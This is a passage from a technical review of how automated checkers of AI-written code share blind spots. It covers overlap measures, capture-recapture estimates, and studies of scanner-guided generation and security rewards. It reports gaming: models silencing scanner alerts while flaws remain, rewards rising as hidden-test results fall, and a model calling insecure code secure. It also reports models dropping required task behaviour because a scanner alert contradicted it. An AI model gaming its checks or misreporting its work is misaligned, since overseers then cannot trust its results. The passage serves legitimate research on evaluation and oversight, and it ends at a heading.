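*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) fits beta distributions to real acceptance counts and suggests lower correlations than Han's example. For wrong answers, its typical concentration is about 14 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 60 to 270 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If that concentration corresponds to *a* + *b* in Han's model, the correlation between verdicts is about 0.07 on MATH-500 and below 0.02 on GPQA. These figures probably leave out part of the correlation, because the paper models differences between tasks separately.

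### Measures for two checkers

Suppose a reference check has identified 100 faulty outputs. Checker A catches 60 of them, and checker B catches 50, including 40 that A also catches. A misses 40, B misses 50, and 30 get past both, compared with about 20 if the misses were independent.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional miss rate | errors both miss ÷ errors A misses | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% |
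| Phi | covariance of the misses ÷ product of their standard deviations | 0.10 ÷ 0.245 = 0.41 |
| Kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Effective number of votes | *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × average phi], for *k* checkers | 2 ÷ 1.41 = 1.42 |

The *conditional miss rate* measures how much gets past the second check. On its own, it doesn't show whether B shares A's weaknesses or is simply a poor checker. Comparing it with B's ordinary miss rate of 50% shows some overlap here. In a single reading, Dong's auditor missed 89% of the errors that survived the visible tests, but Dong discarded the programs that failed those tests, so there is no ordinary miss rate to compare it with.

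*Phi* is the usual correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no results. It is 0 when misses are independent, and it reaches 1 only if the two checkers miss exactly the same errors. If their miss rates differ, phi can be low even when one checker misses everything the other does. Suppose A misses 5% of errors and B misses 50%, including all the errors A misses. B then catches none of the errors that get past A, so its conditional miss rate is 100%, yet phi is only 0.23.

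*Kappa* compares how often two checkers agree with how often they would agree by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) describe a version for models' mistakes, called error consistency, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Kappa counts shared catches as well as shared misses, and it is 0.10 in the example of the useless checker. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, prefers phi, arguing that kappa mixes dependence with how common the errors are.

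Error consistency also treats two models as agreeing if they both get a question wrong, even when they give different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues therefore propose *chance-adjusted similarity*, which they call CAPA. It keeps kappa's formula but changes both kinds of agreement. Observed agreement becomes the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one from its own probabilities. Chance agreement, for questions with *n* options, becomes:

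*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) ÷ (*n* − 1)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If two models fail on the same half of a set of four-option questions but always choose different wrong options, their error consistency is 1 and their CAPA is 0.25. The two measures are the same for plain accept-or-reject verdicts. CAPA can even be 0 for identical models, if they give 50% to each option of every two-option question. If researchers compute CAPA from questions the models answer, it measures how similarly the models solve problems, which may not match how similarly they check another model's work.

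The *repeated-verdict correlation* in Han's example compares a checker with itself. It equals the variance of α divided by *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average α. For a beta distribution, this is 1 ÷ (*a* + *b* + 1). Two verdicts per error are enough to estimate it. If a checker accepts 30% of errors on a single reading and 15.3% on both of two readings, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.09) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.3. The correlation does not measure how a different checker would do on the same errors.

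A few repeated verdicts per error also cannot show whether accuracy has a ceiling. Han simulated two cases, one in which the checker always accepts 10% of errors and one in which it accepts the same 10% with probability 97%. Accuracy has a ceiling of 91% in the first case and no ceiling in the second. Five verdicts per error were barely enough to distinguish the cases, while 50 distinguished them clearly.

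### Which outputs to count, and the role of difficulty

All these measures depend on which outputs are included. Suppose 10% of outputs are faulty, two checkers each independently miss 26% of the faulty ones, and neither ever rejects a correct output. Phi is 0 among the faulty outputs but 0.24 across all outputs, because both checkers make all their errors on the same tenth of the outputs. A study of blind spots should therefore calculate phi and kappa among faulty outputs only.

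Variation in difficulty has a similar effect. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied automatic graders that scored eight answers to each mathematics question during training. Grading errors on answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. Differences in difficulty alone may explain some of this correlation, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, but Xin did not separate this effect from errors caused by a shared answer format.

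Whether to adjust for difficulty depends on the purpose. The decision to add a release gate should rest on the unadjusted figure, since an error that gets through does the same damage whatever made it hard to catch. To find the cause of an overlap, researchers need to separate difficulty from shared weaknesses. Kohli does this by using disagreement among human annotators to define bands of difficulty, simulating judges who vote independently within each band, and comparing the real panel with the simulated one.

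### Panels of three or more

The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent checkers whose vote share would have the same variance as the panel's. Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people from one household. The number cannot exceed 1 divided by the average correlation, so at a correlation of 0.1, a panel of 1,000 has about ten effective votes. Kohli found that nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. Kohli also gives a version that does not assume equal correlations, which divides the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix.

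Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, stress that the number of votes a panel is worth does not predict how accurate its majority vote will be. In their tests, a panel worth 3.8 votes was slightly less accurate than one worth 1.4. They also found that if errors are concentrated in a vulnerable group of judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority's decisions get worse.

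For a stack of gates, the important figure is the share of errors that every checker misses, and pairwise correlations cannot determine it. Chen (2026) proves this for three or more models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* Suppose, for example, that there are four equally common types of error and three checkers. In one arrangement, all three checkers miss the first type, and each of the other types gets past a different checker. In another, all three catch the first type, and each of the other types gets past a different pair of checkers. In both arrangements, each checker misses half of all errors, every pair jointly misses a quarter, phi is 0 and the effective number of votes is 3. But 25% of errors get past all three checkers in the first arrangement, and none do in the second.

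When a model estimates joint failures from pairwise correlations, the result depends on which type of correlation is used. Chen tried to predict how often 67 language models would all fail the same mathematics problem. The ordinary correlation between yes-or-no results gave 0.16%. The *tetrachoric* correlation, which assumes that a continuous score lies behind each yes or no, gave 2.1%, still below the actual rate of 5.2%.

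### Capture-recapture

Without a reference check, an investigator knows only what the checkers found. *Capture-recapture*, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates the rest from the overlap. In the earlier example, A found 60 errors and B found 50, with 40 in common. B therefore found two thirds of the errors that A found. If the two checkers are independent, B should also have found two thirds of all errors, and since B found 50, the total should be 75:

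estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

The checkers found 70 different errors between them. The estimate implies that five remain, but the true total is 100, so 30 remain. B did better on the errors that A found than on errors in general, so the overlap made B look more thorough than it was. Positive correlation always biases this estimate downward, and negative correlation biases it upward. The more two checkers' blind spots overlap, the more the method underestimates the number of errors that remain.

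Software engineers have long used capture-recapture to decide when to stop inspecting a document. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) explains that the less inspectors' findings overlap, the more defects the document probably contains. It states that a usable estimate requires at least four inspectors. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the counts needed for two inspectors: defects found only by the first, only by the second, and by both.

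More complex versions relax some of the assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four models, which differ in whether they allow for some bugs being harder to find and for some testers being better at finding them. Allowing for hard bugs reduces the bias, but no version can count bugs that every checker is certain to miss, because those bugs never appear in the data.

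*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) estimates how often users will run into bugs that nobody has yet recorded. It divides the number of bugs seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. In simulations with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%. On average the estimate is never too low. But it assumes that whoever encounters a bug recognizes it, and a checker doesn't recognize the bugs in its blind spot.

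### Why planted bugs give the wrong answer

An investigator who plants bugs in correct programs knows where every bug is and doesn't have to search for faulty outputs. But the investigator also decides how common each type of error is, and the conditional miss rate depends on that mix. In the two-type example from the previous section, 20% of the generator's errors are hard, and a near-copy of A misses 65% of the errors that get past A. If only 5% of a planted set is hard, the same near-copy misses 36% of the errors that get past A, which makes it look much more useful than it is.

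Dong's results for planted faults varied widely. In small scientific reports, the auditor flagged 23 of 25 planted fabrications, such as a result that was wrong by a factor of 1,000 everywhere it appeared. In tables of data, it flagged 65 of 140 planted faults but missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which the values to be predicted had been shuffled. A different selection of faults could therefore have produced a very different score. We also can't tell from these figures how well the auditor would catch a generator's own errors, of which it caught 30% in eight readings of ordinary code.

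Han's method for measuring α uses only the generator's own errors. Training the generator changes the mix of those errors, so an investigator has to repeat the measurement after each round. Planted bugs can still show that a particular blind spot exists, but not how often a generator's errors fall into it.

### What a study would cost

Suppose a generator produces 10,000 outputs, of which 10% are faulty. Checker A misses 26% of the faulty outputs and accepts all the correct ones. It rejects 740 outputs and accepts 9,260, including 260 faulty ones. To find all 260, investigators have to run the reference check on all 9,260 accepted outputs, or about 36 checks for each faulty output they find. If each check takes an expert ten minutes, the review would take about 1,540 hours. Hidden tests or automated exploits would take far less time, if the task allows them.

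If B missed 65% of the 260 errors that A missed, the 95% confidence interval would be about six percentage points either way, easily excluding the 26% expected under independence. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about nine points between B's miss rate on those errors and its miss rate on the 740 that A caught.

A random sample of only 1,000 of the accepted outputs would include about 28 surviving errors, and the interval would widen to 18 points either way. Rajput and colleagues had between 70 and 170 wrong answers for each pair of models, so their 55% miss rate has an interval of 44% to 66%. Measuring a better checker requires a larger sample. If A missed only 1% of faulty outputs, finding 260 surviving errors would take 260,000 outputs.

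The errors that both checkers miss are among the outputs that both accept, so checking only the outputs that B flags saves money but cannot find them. If B is independent of A, about 68 of the 9,068 outputs that both accept are errors. The checkers' own records are no substitute for examining those outputs. In one of Rajput and colleagues' training runs, the error rate estimated from the checker's verdicts stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

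Errors from the same task partly repeat one another, so they provide less information than the same number of independent errors. If the 260 surviving errors came in pairs from the same task, and B's verdicts within each pair had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide as much information as about 173 independent errors. Dong's 110 faulty programs came from only 56 problems, so Dong calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole problems. In simulations with a true rate of 3%, however, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true rate only about 80% of the time.

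Mistakes in the reference check can make independent checkers look correlated. Suppose A and B are independent, but the reference check wrongly fails 1% of the 9,000 correct outputs. Both checkers rightly accept these 90 outputs, and the study counts each one as a joint miss. B's miss rate among the outputs A missed then appears to be 45% instead of 26%, while its overall miss rate appears to be only 32%. Dong's data may contain errors of this kind. Three families of AI auditors never flagged 57 of the 110 faulty programs in 20 readings, and two AI raters judged that in 44 of those 57 cases the specification did not settle which answer the hidden tests should expect.

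## Experiments that guide code generation with a scanner

A scanner can shape code without training the model, by reporting flaws in a draft for the model to revise. To test whether the remaining flaws lie mostly in the scanner's blind spots, researchers need a reference check that wasn't used in the revision. Lunghi and colleagues ran the most direct experiment of this kind in November 2026.

### How the experiment worked

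Lunghi and colleagues designed two methods that run Semgrep each time the model completes a line. When an alert appears, *Steering* deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. *Comment* instead inserts the warning into the code as a comment. They compared these with FDSP, an older method that starts from a finished draft. The model turns the scanner's report into several candidate fixes and keeps revising until the scanner reports nothing or five rounds have passed. They ran FDSP with Bandit, its usual scanner, and with Semgrep. Their control was Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and revises its own code without a scanner. The experiment covered Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

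The tasks, all in Python, came from three benchmarks. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with security tests. The 84 tasks from BaxBench involve writing web servers, which are tested with working exploits. RiskyPy has 73 tasks and includes only those for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a strong model's solution. An AI judge, GPT-5.1, decided whether RiskyPy programs worked and whether they were secure. Two experienced engineers labelled 50 of these programs as secure or not and agreed on only 33. The judge agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, and it matched 85% of the labels they agreed on.

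### Flaws the scanners could not see

Scanner guidance can only fix flaws that the scanner reports. On SecEvalPlus, between 62% and 87% of the working programs generated without guidance failed at least one security test, depending on the model. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of these insecure programs. Even if a model had repaired every flagged program, more than 94% of the insecure ones would have remained. No method significantly improved security on this benchmark.

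*SPLASH* found nearly as large a gap on 899 other tasks. Scanners reported the right type of weakness in 15% of programs that worked but were insecure, and reported the same type in 12% of secure ones.

When two scanners already miss 94% of insecure programs, filtering can barely concentrate the errors any further, because almost all of them survive. RiskyPy is the better test of concentration because the scanners flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure working programs on its tasks.

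### Alert-free programs and secure programs

The 12 comparisons mentioned earlier all come from RiskyPy and cover Steering, Comment and the two versions of FDSP, each with three models. The share of programs that worked and triggered no alert rose by 12 to 48 percentage points in every comparison. The share that worked and that the judge rated secure rose significantly only for DeepSeek, by 11.9 points with Steering and 13.7 with the Bandit version of FDSP. For the two Qwen models, changes in this share ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 0.5, so a large benefit that the samples were too small to detect is unlikely.

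The count of 12 excludes a fifth scanner-guided method, PromSec, which rewrites the prompt to reduce Bandit's findings. PromSec broke so many of the Qwen models' programs that the share of programs that both worked and raised no alerts fell.

Lunghi and colleagues suggest that optimizing against a scanner can sometimes make vulnerabilities less visible without fixing them. But a gap between the number of alert-free programs and the number judged secure could appear even if no flaw had been hidden. The judge already considered 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs secure, and removing the alert from one of these raises the alert-free total but cannot raise the secure total. Repairs also broke programs, including some that had been secure.

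False alarms are also common outside guided generation. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared Semgrep's verdicts with those of human reviewers on 1,080 generated samples. Semgrep rated 60% of the samples secure and the reviewers rated 61% secure, but the two agreed on only 65% of the samples.

The published percentages for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B are enough to reconstruct what happened to its 73 RiskyPy programs when Semgrep guided FDSP.

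| Program | Without guidance | With Semgrep-guided FDSP |
|---|---|---|
| Works, flagged, secure | 16 | 0 |
| Works, flagged, insecure | 24 | 0 |
| Works, alert-free, secure | 7 | 20 |
| Works, alert-free, insecure | 6 | 14 |
| Does not work | 20 | 39 |

With guidance, the number of working, alert-free programs rose from 13 to 34, while the number of working, secure programs fell from 23 to 20. False alarms and broken programs explain much of this difference. However, the two scanners together missed 6 of the 30 insecure working programs (20%) without guidance and all 14 with it.

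Semgrep's misses among those 14 are expected, because the loop ran until Semgrep reported nothing. Bandit also flagged none of the 14, although this version of the loop didn't use it. Qwen2.5-72B shows the same pattern over three runs. The scanners missed 20 of its 105 insecure working programs without guidance and at least 41 of 55 with Semgrep-guided FDSP.

These counts support both concentration and overlap, but they do not show that the model learned to hide flaws. Among the 14-billion-parameter model's working programs that raised no alerts, about 46% were insecure without guidance (6 of 13) and 41% were insecure with it (14 of 34). With guidance, there were more alert-free programs and no flagged ones, but an alert-free program was no more likely to be insecure than before.

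Shared rules also explain the overlap. Semgrep and Bandit both check for the most frequent patterns in these benchmarks, including the use of `eval` (which runs text as code), unpickling, shell commands and XML parsing. On RiskyPy, the share of programs that each scanner flagged fell from 74.0% to 1.4% in this comparison. A clean Bandit result after a Semgrep-guided repair is therefore weak evidence of security, and the overlap between these two scanners is little evidence of what a scanner with different rules would find.

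### Alerts that disappear while a program stays insecure

Lunghi and colleagues also followed individual alerts during Steering. They labelled a case *silenced* if the rule no longer fired and the program worked but was still insecure, and *solved* if guidance turned a working but insecure program into a working and secure one. On RiskyPy, 8.6% to 12.1% of cases were silenced, depending on the model. The share of solved cases was 1.5% for the smaller Qwen model, 6.5% for the larger one and 25.0% for DeepSeek.

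The silenced share is an upper limit on how often guidance hid a flaw. The verdict in each case covers the whole program, so a model that properly replaced an unsafe XML parser would still count as silencing the alert if the program had an unrelated flaw elsewhere. For the same reason, the solved share is a lower limit on how often guidance fixed the flaw. Counting the silenced cases that still contain the original flaw in another form would require inspecting the code or testing an attack on that flaw.

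### The gains on DeepSeek

Guidance made DeepSeek's RiskyPy programs more secure. The table shows the share of all tasks in each category, averaged over three runs, and how much text each method generated compared with the unguided model.

| Method | Works | Works and alert-free | Works and secure | Text generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 10.0% | 52.5% | 1.0× |
| Self-Refine (no scanner) | 89.5% | 26.5% | 63.5% | 18.3× |
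| Comment | 81.3% | 22.4% | 45.7% | 1.9× |
| Steering | 82.2% | 57.1% | 64.4% | 1.7× |
| FDSP with Bandit | 77.6% | 53.9% | 66.2% | 9.8× |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 71.7% | 58.4% | 61.6% | 8.5× |

With Steering, the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell from 43.8% to 17.8%, though some of that decline came from programs that stopped working. Self-Refine, which used no scanner, improved security by 11.0 points, nearly as much as Steering's 11.9. But it raised the share of programs without alerts by only 16 points, while Steering raised it by 47. Steering's extra improvement of about 30 points on the scanner's measure thus came with almost no extra security, possibly because DeepSeek left harmless code alone when it reviewed its own work but rewrote it when Semgrep flagged it. The scanner mainly reduced the amount of text needed for revision, as Steering used less than a tenth as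 much as Self-Refine.

The kind of repair also mattered. Swapping Python's standard XML parser for a safer one is a local change, and it helped DeepSeek and, slightly, Qwen2.5-72B. Removing `eval` usually means restructuring the program. Across all three benchmarks, DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23. Qwen2.5-72B did little better overall than the 14-billion-parameter model, so size alone does not explain the difference. Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules ever interrupted Steering, so these results rest on a small part of the rule set.

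### Overcompliance

On BaxBench, models usually followed a Semgrep alert that contradicted the task. The benchmark's specifications require each server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections from outside the server's container. Semgrep has a rule against this because such an address can expose a server unintentionally. The prompt told the models to ignore any recommendation that conflicted with the task, but they still removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule fired and the unguided program had worked. Lunghi and colleagues call this *overcompliance*.

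A server that accepts connections only from its own machine fails the functional tests, but the exploits cannot reach it either. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's servers that an exploit could compromise fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and resisted attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Bandit-guided FDSP reduced successful attacks to zero, but only 2.4% of its servers worked. Even with a reference check as strong as a live exploit, a useless repair can therefore count as a success unless the study also requires the program to work.

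The models did not act on every alert. Another Semgrep rule flags requests to web addresses that a program receives at runtime, which many RiskyPy tasks require. DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53% of those cases. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts that conflict with the specification before the model sees them, because telling the model to ignore them was not enough.

### Training and testing with the same scanner

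In two other projects, the scanner that guided the model also supplied the final security score. *SecureCodeRL* trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on competitive-programming problems, with a reward based 40% on Bandit's results and 60% on functional performance. In an evaluation with 20 prompts per model, Bandit flagged none of the outputs, including those from the version before reinforcement learning. The security score therefore could not distinguish the models, so the study cannot show whether the security reward had any effect. A cruder count of suspicious text patterns rose in the best-performing version. The paper attributes this rise to longer and more varied programs and treats Bandit as the reference.

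The choice of tasks contributes to the problem, because programs that read numbers and print an answer rarely need to handle passwords, databases or untrusted files.

*SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used more relevant tasks. It optimized the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task, and left the model unchanged. The procedure finds ordinary coding requests that lead a model to write code flagged by Semgrep, then rephrases them into a collection of 80,000 prompts. An optimizer then repeatedly rewrites the system prompt, using Semgrep's verdicts as its reward. On 250 new prompts, the resulting instructions reduced the rate of flagged programs by up to 48%, with little change in how often programs passed tests written by a language model. The instructions also helped on 203 tasks adapted from real conversations with coding agents.

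The new tasks fairly test whether the instructions work beyond the prompts used to develop them. But Semgrep scored those tasks too, so the programs may be safer or may only avoid the patterns that Semgrep detects. Semgrep's alerts fell for every weakness type except code injection and missing authentication. Einstein and colleagues suggest that authentication depends on wider design decisions that a single file may not capture. Their software can run CodeQL in place of Semgrep, so scoring the same outputs with a second scanner should be fairly easy. A scanner that shares Semgrep's rules would add less than security tests or exploits would.

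The experiment also tested repeated scanning. Semgrep checked each program, and if it found a problem, the model received the line number and rewrote the program, up to 36 times. A few attempts with the optimized instructions left fewer flagged programs than 30 attempts with ordinary ones. The experiment did not measure how many flaws remained in the programs that Semgrep finally passed. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, warns that measuring security with scanners alone overestimates it by 7 to 21 times.

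### Rewards tested by other means

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* describes SecCoderX, a system that replaces the scanner with a learned detector. According to the paper, scanners are unsuitable as a reward because they cover too few weakness types, run slowly and often need complete programs that compile. The detector is told which CWE type to look for. On four sets of labelled code, it caught 81% of the vulnerable samples on average, but only 59% of its alarms were correct. To stop the model from earning reward with empty or drastically simplified programs, the system also compares each program's length and structure with those of the original model's answer.

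The final tests used checks other than this detector. CyberSecEval has its own vulnerability checker, and CWEval runs functional and security tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of secure programs rose from 61.5% to 69.4% on CyberSecEval and from 33.6% to 38.7% on CWEval. When the researchers removed the vulnerability reward and kept the other reward terms, almost all of the average gain disappeared. Training with an inaccurate detector can therefore make a model's code more secure as measured by other checks.

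The gain was smaller when programs also had to work. On CWEval, a combined score for security and function rose from 32.9% to 34.3% for that model and from 30.4% to 34.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model, but fell from 19.0% to 18.1% for CodeLlama-7B. On CyberSecEval, where an AI judge assessed whether programs worked, the combined score rose for all three models.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of feedback under the same conditions. The paper's own system, FALCON, runs a program on hostile inputs and judges the recorded behaviour. In one experiment, GPT-5.4-mini revised its answers to CWEval's 119 tasks over five rounds. Neither the model nor the source of feedback could see the benchmark's tests. For each source, the table shows the change in the share of programs that source judged secure and the change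 in the share that passed both the hidden functional and security tests.

| Source of feedback | Change by its own verdict | Change on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| AI judge reading the code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| Security tests written by an AI model | +11.8 | −1.7 |
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |

When CodeQL guided the model, results on the hidden tests improved at least as much as results on CodeQL itself. The effect amounts to about eight tasks, but it does not support the idea that the model was merely learning to avoid alerts. In a separate test on CWEval, CodeQL missed 66% of insecure cases and wrongly flagged 18% of secure ones. Two other OpenAI models judging source code missed only 28% to 30% of insecure cases but wrongly flagged about half of the secure ones. A checker that misses fewer flaws can therefore be a worse guide if its false alarms lead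 the model to rewrite secure code.

Le and colleagues got a less reassuring result with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on 655 tasks with several security rewards, always combined with an equal reward for passing functional tests. They then evaluated the models on 164 new tasks with tests that none of the rewards had used. REAL is an existing reward based on static analysis, and SecCodePRM is a learned model that scores code for security.

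| Security reward | Works and secure, 3B model | Works and secure, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL + SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON + REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON + SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model steadily earned more of the reward it was trained on. But when the 3-billion-parameter model was trained on REAL or SecCodePRM alone, its performance on the hidden tests eventually declined while its reward kept rising. We would expect this if the model had begun to exploit errors in the reward. The hidden-test score combines function and security, however, so the decline alone does not show whether the model was writing more vulnerable code or more broken code.

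Averaging REAL with SecCodePRM brought no improvement over REAL alone, while adding either one to FALCON did better than FALCON alone. Overlapping blind spots would explain this, since REAL's scanner and SecCodePRM's learned model both read source code and FALCON observes a running program. Another possible explanation is that FALCON is more accurate. To separate these explanations, the study would have to report how often the rewards missed the same faulty programs. FALCON can catch a flaw only if it finds an input that triggers it, and during training it used a fixed set of attacks that a model could eventually learn to survive.

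### Scanner and exploit verdicts on the same patches

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) train models to plant and detect weaknesses in code changes. As part of this project, they compared a static analyzer's verdicts with the results of real exploits on 600 AI-written changes to an application. Most training studies lack this kind of direct comparison.

| | Exploit worked | No exploit worked |
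|---|---|---|
| Scanner reported a flaw | 390 | 35 |
| Scanner reported nothing | 19 | 156 |

The scanner missed 19 of the 409 exploitable changes (4.6%) and wrongly flagged 35 of the other 191 (18.3%). It erred mainly by over-flagging, the opposite of the SecEvalPlus result. The scanner's verdict was not part of the reward, so training did not favor code that would fool it. The miss rate could be higher among flaws that survive training against this scanner.

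The task also favored the scanner. Pahwa and colleagues planted known types of weakness at sites chosen in advance. They found many of those sites with a list of dangerous function calls that the scanner also used, and for several weakness types the scanner helped confirm which sites were suitable. Because the flaws were selected partly with its own rules, the scanner should miss few of them. Some of the 35 apparent false alarms could be real weaknesses, because each exploit tested only for the planted type.

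Whether false alarms or misses matter more depends on what the reward encourages. Pahwa and colleagues rewarded one model for creating real weaknesses, so a false alarm would have rewarded it for a harmless change. A model trained to write secure code benefits instead when the scanner misses a weakness. If the scanner had been its only security reward, the 19 exploitable changes that the scanner passed would have received the full security reward.

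## Audits of AI-written code that scanners pass

Pahwa and colleagues' scanner missed few exploitable changes, but its rules had helped select the flaws. In most audits, researchers instead start with finished programs, record what the scanners report, and then examine the same programs by another method.

The share of scanner-approved programs that are faulty is easy to confuse with the scanner's miss rate, which is the share of faulty programs that it approves. Unlike the miss rate, the first share depends on how common faults were before scanning. Calculating the miss rate requires a reference check on the flagged programs as well as the approved ones. Neither is enough to determine whether two scanners miss the same faults.

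### Exploits against files that two scanners passed

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, started with 1,355 Python files from three security datasets. Bandit or Semgrep flagged 701, leaving 654 that both had passed. An AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano then read each of these files five times, and the researchers kept the suspected weaknesses that came up in at least three readings, 394 in 235 files. A second agent wrote attacks for each one, ran them in an isolated container, and confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 files. Counting files with only partial evidence of exploitability, the total was 95, or 14.5% of those the scanners had passed.

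This figure leaves out some flaws and may include false ones. The second agent never attacked the 419 files in which the first had found nothing, and the container had no network access, which some attacks need. False confirmations are possible because both agents used the same small model and no human analyst checked their verdicts. The second agent confirmed all 29 suspicions about predictable random numbers, but Pourleyli and colleagues acknowledge that this often means only showing that the program uses an ordinary random-number generator, which the first agent had already noticed. None of the suspected code injections, usually a more serious flaw, led to a confirmed exploit.

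The choice of files strongly affected the result. RedCode, a collection of risky scenarios for testing coding agents, supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses. CyberNative, which consists of deliberately vulnerable code written by language models, supplied 12, and SecurityEval, the only dataset built from curated coding tasks, supplied two. A clean report from both scanners does not rule out an exploitable flaw, but the 14.5% figure should not be taken as an estimate of how often a coding assistant's scanner-clean code is exploitable.

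Neither scanner's rules seem to cover some types of weakness. Neither reported a missing authorization check or weak password hashing in any of the 1,355 files, but the second agent confirmed six missing checks and nine cases of weak hashing. The scanners also never reported CWE-338, the use of a weak random-number generator, but Bandit reported the broader category CWE-330, so that gap may be partly due to labeling.

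### Programs that pass because they do not work

A program can also get past a scanner because it is broken. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) audited the secure-coding methods SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on Python tasks. It compared the verdicts of two scanners and an AI judge with the results of tests that cover both function and security. The table gives each result as a share of the programs that the method should have produced.

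| Method | Secure by CodeQL | Secure by Bandit | Secure by GPT-4o | Passes the tests | Does not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 20.6% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

The paper reports that 54.6% of SafeCoder's programs are secure, but that only 10.2% are secure and working when they must pass CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the tests. It attributes the 54.6% to CodeQL, but the figure comes from Bandit. The 10.2% cannot be the share that passes all four checks if only 3.0% of programs pass the tests. The combined figures for SVEN and SafeCoder are almost the same as those from GPT-4o's check alone, which suggests that the combination leaves out the tests.

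Programs that do not run explain much, but not all, of the gap between scanners and tests. SafeCoder programs that failed to run and those that passed the tests would together account for only 40.0 of CodeQL's 64.8 points, even if all of them had passed CodeQL. At least 24.8% of the expected programs therefore ran and passed CodeQL but failed a test. The tests combine function and security, so the results do not show how many of these programs were vulnerable.

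Tessa and colleagues also reversed security advice in the prompts, for example by changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". The share of PromSec's programs that passed the tests fell from 13.3% to 3.1%, and more than 70% no longer ran. Its CodeQL score still rose slightly, to 99.4%, so the scanner results alone would have suggested that the attack had made the code safer.

### Human labels for two scanners

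Firouzi and Ghafari's 1,080 human-reviewed samples provide better evidence of overlap, because the reviewers labelled both flagged and unflagged code. GPT-4o wrote ten answers to each of 108 tasks, then criticized and revised every answer, so the remaining flaws were still there after a form of self-review. One reviewer labelled all the samples, a second independently labelled one per task, and the two agreed closely. They found that 39% of the samples contained the weakness the task was designed to elicit.

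CodeQL caught 34% of these vulnerable samples, Semgrep caught 54%, and 30% were caught by both. Firouzi and Ghafari do not calculate how many samples both scanners missed, but these figures imply 42%.

| Out of 100 vulnerable samples | Semgrep caught it | Semgrep missed it |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL caught it | 30 | 4 |
| CodeQL missed it | 24 | 42 |

Both scanners miss 42 of the 100 vulnerable samples, compared with about 30 if their misses were independent. Semgrep misses 46% of all the samples and 64% of those CodeQL misses. CodeQL misses 66% of all the samples and 91% of those Semgrep misses, so running it after Semgrep catches few additional vulnerable samples. The phi coefficient between the two scanners' misses is about 0.49.

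This is direct evidence of overlap on AI-written code, but the estimate is rough, partly because the ten answers to each task resemble one another. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, since CodeQL's recall and precision imply that it agreed with the reviewers on about 68% of samples, but the paper gives 61%. The cause of the overlap is unknown.

One function is supposed to redirect users only to pages on example.com, but an attacker can get around this by writing an address with example.com before an @ sign and a hostile site after it. Browsers treat the first part as a username and open the hostile site. Neither scanner reported a problem, and GPT-4o often presented the code as secure after criticizing its own draft. When the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects, the model found the flaw and fixed it.

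### An AI judge in place of human reviewers

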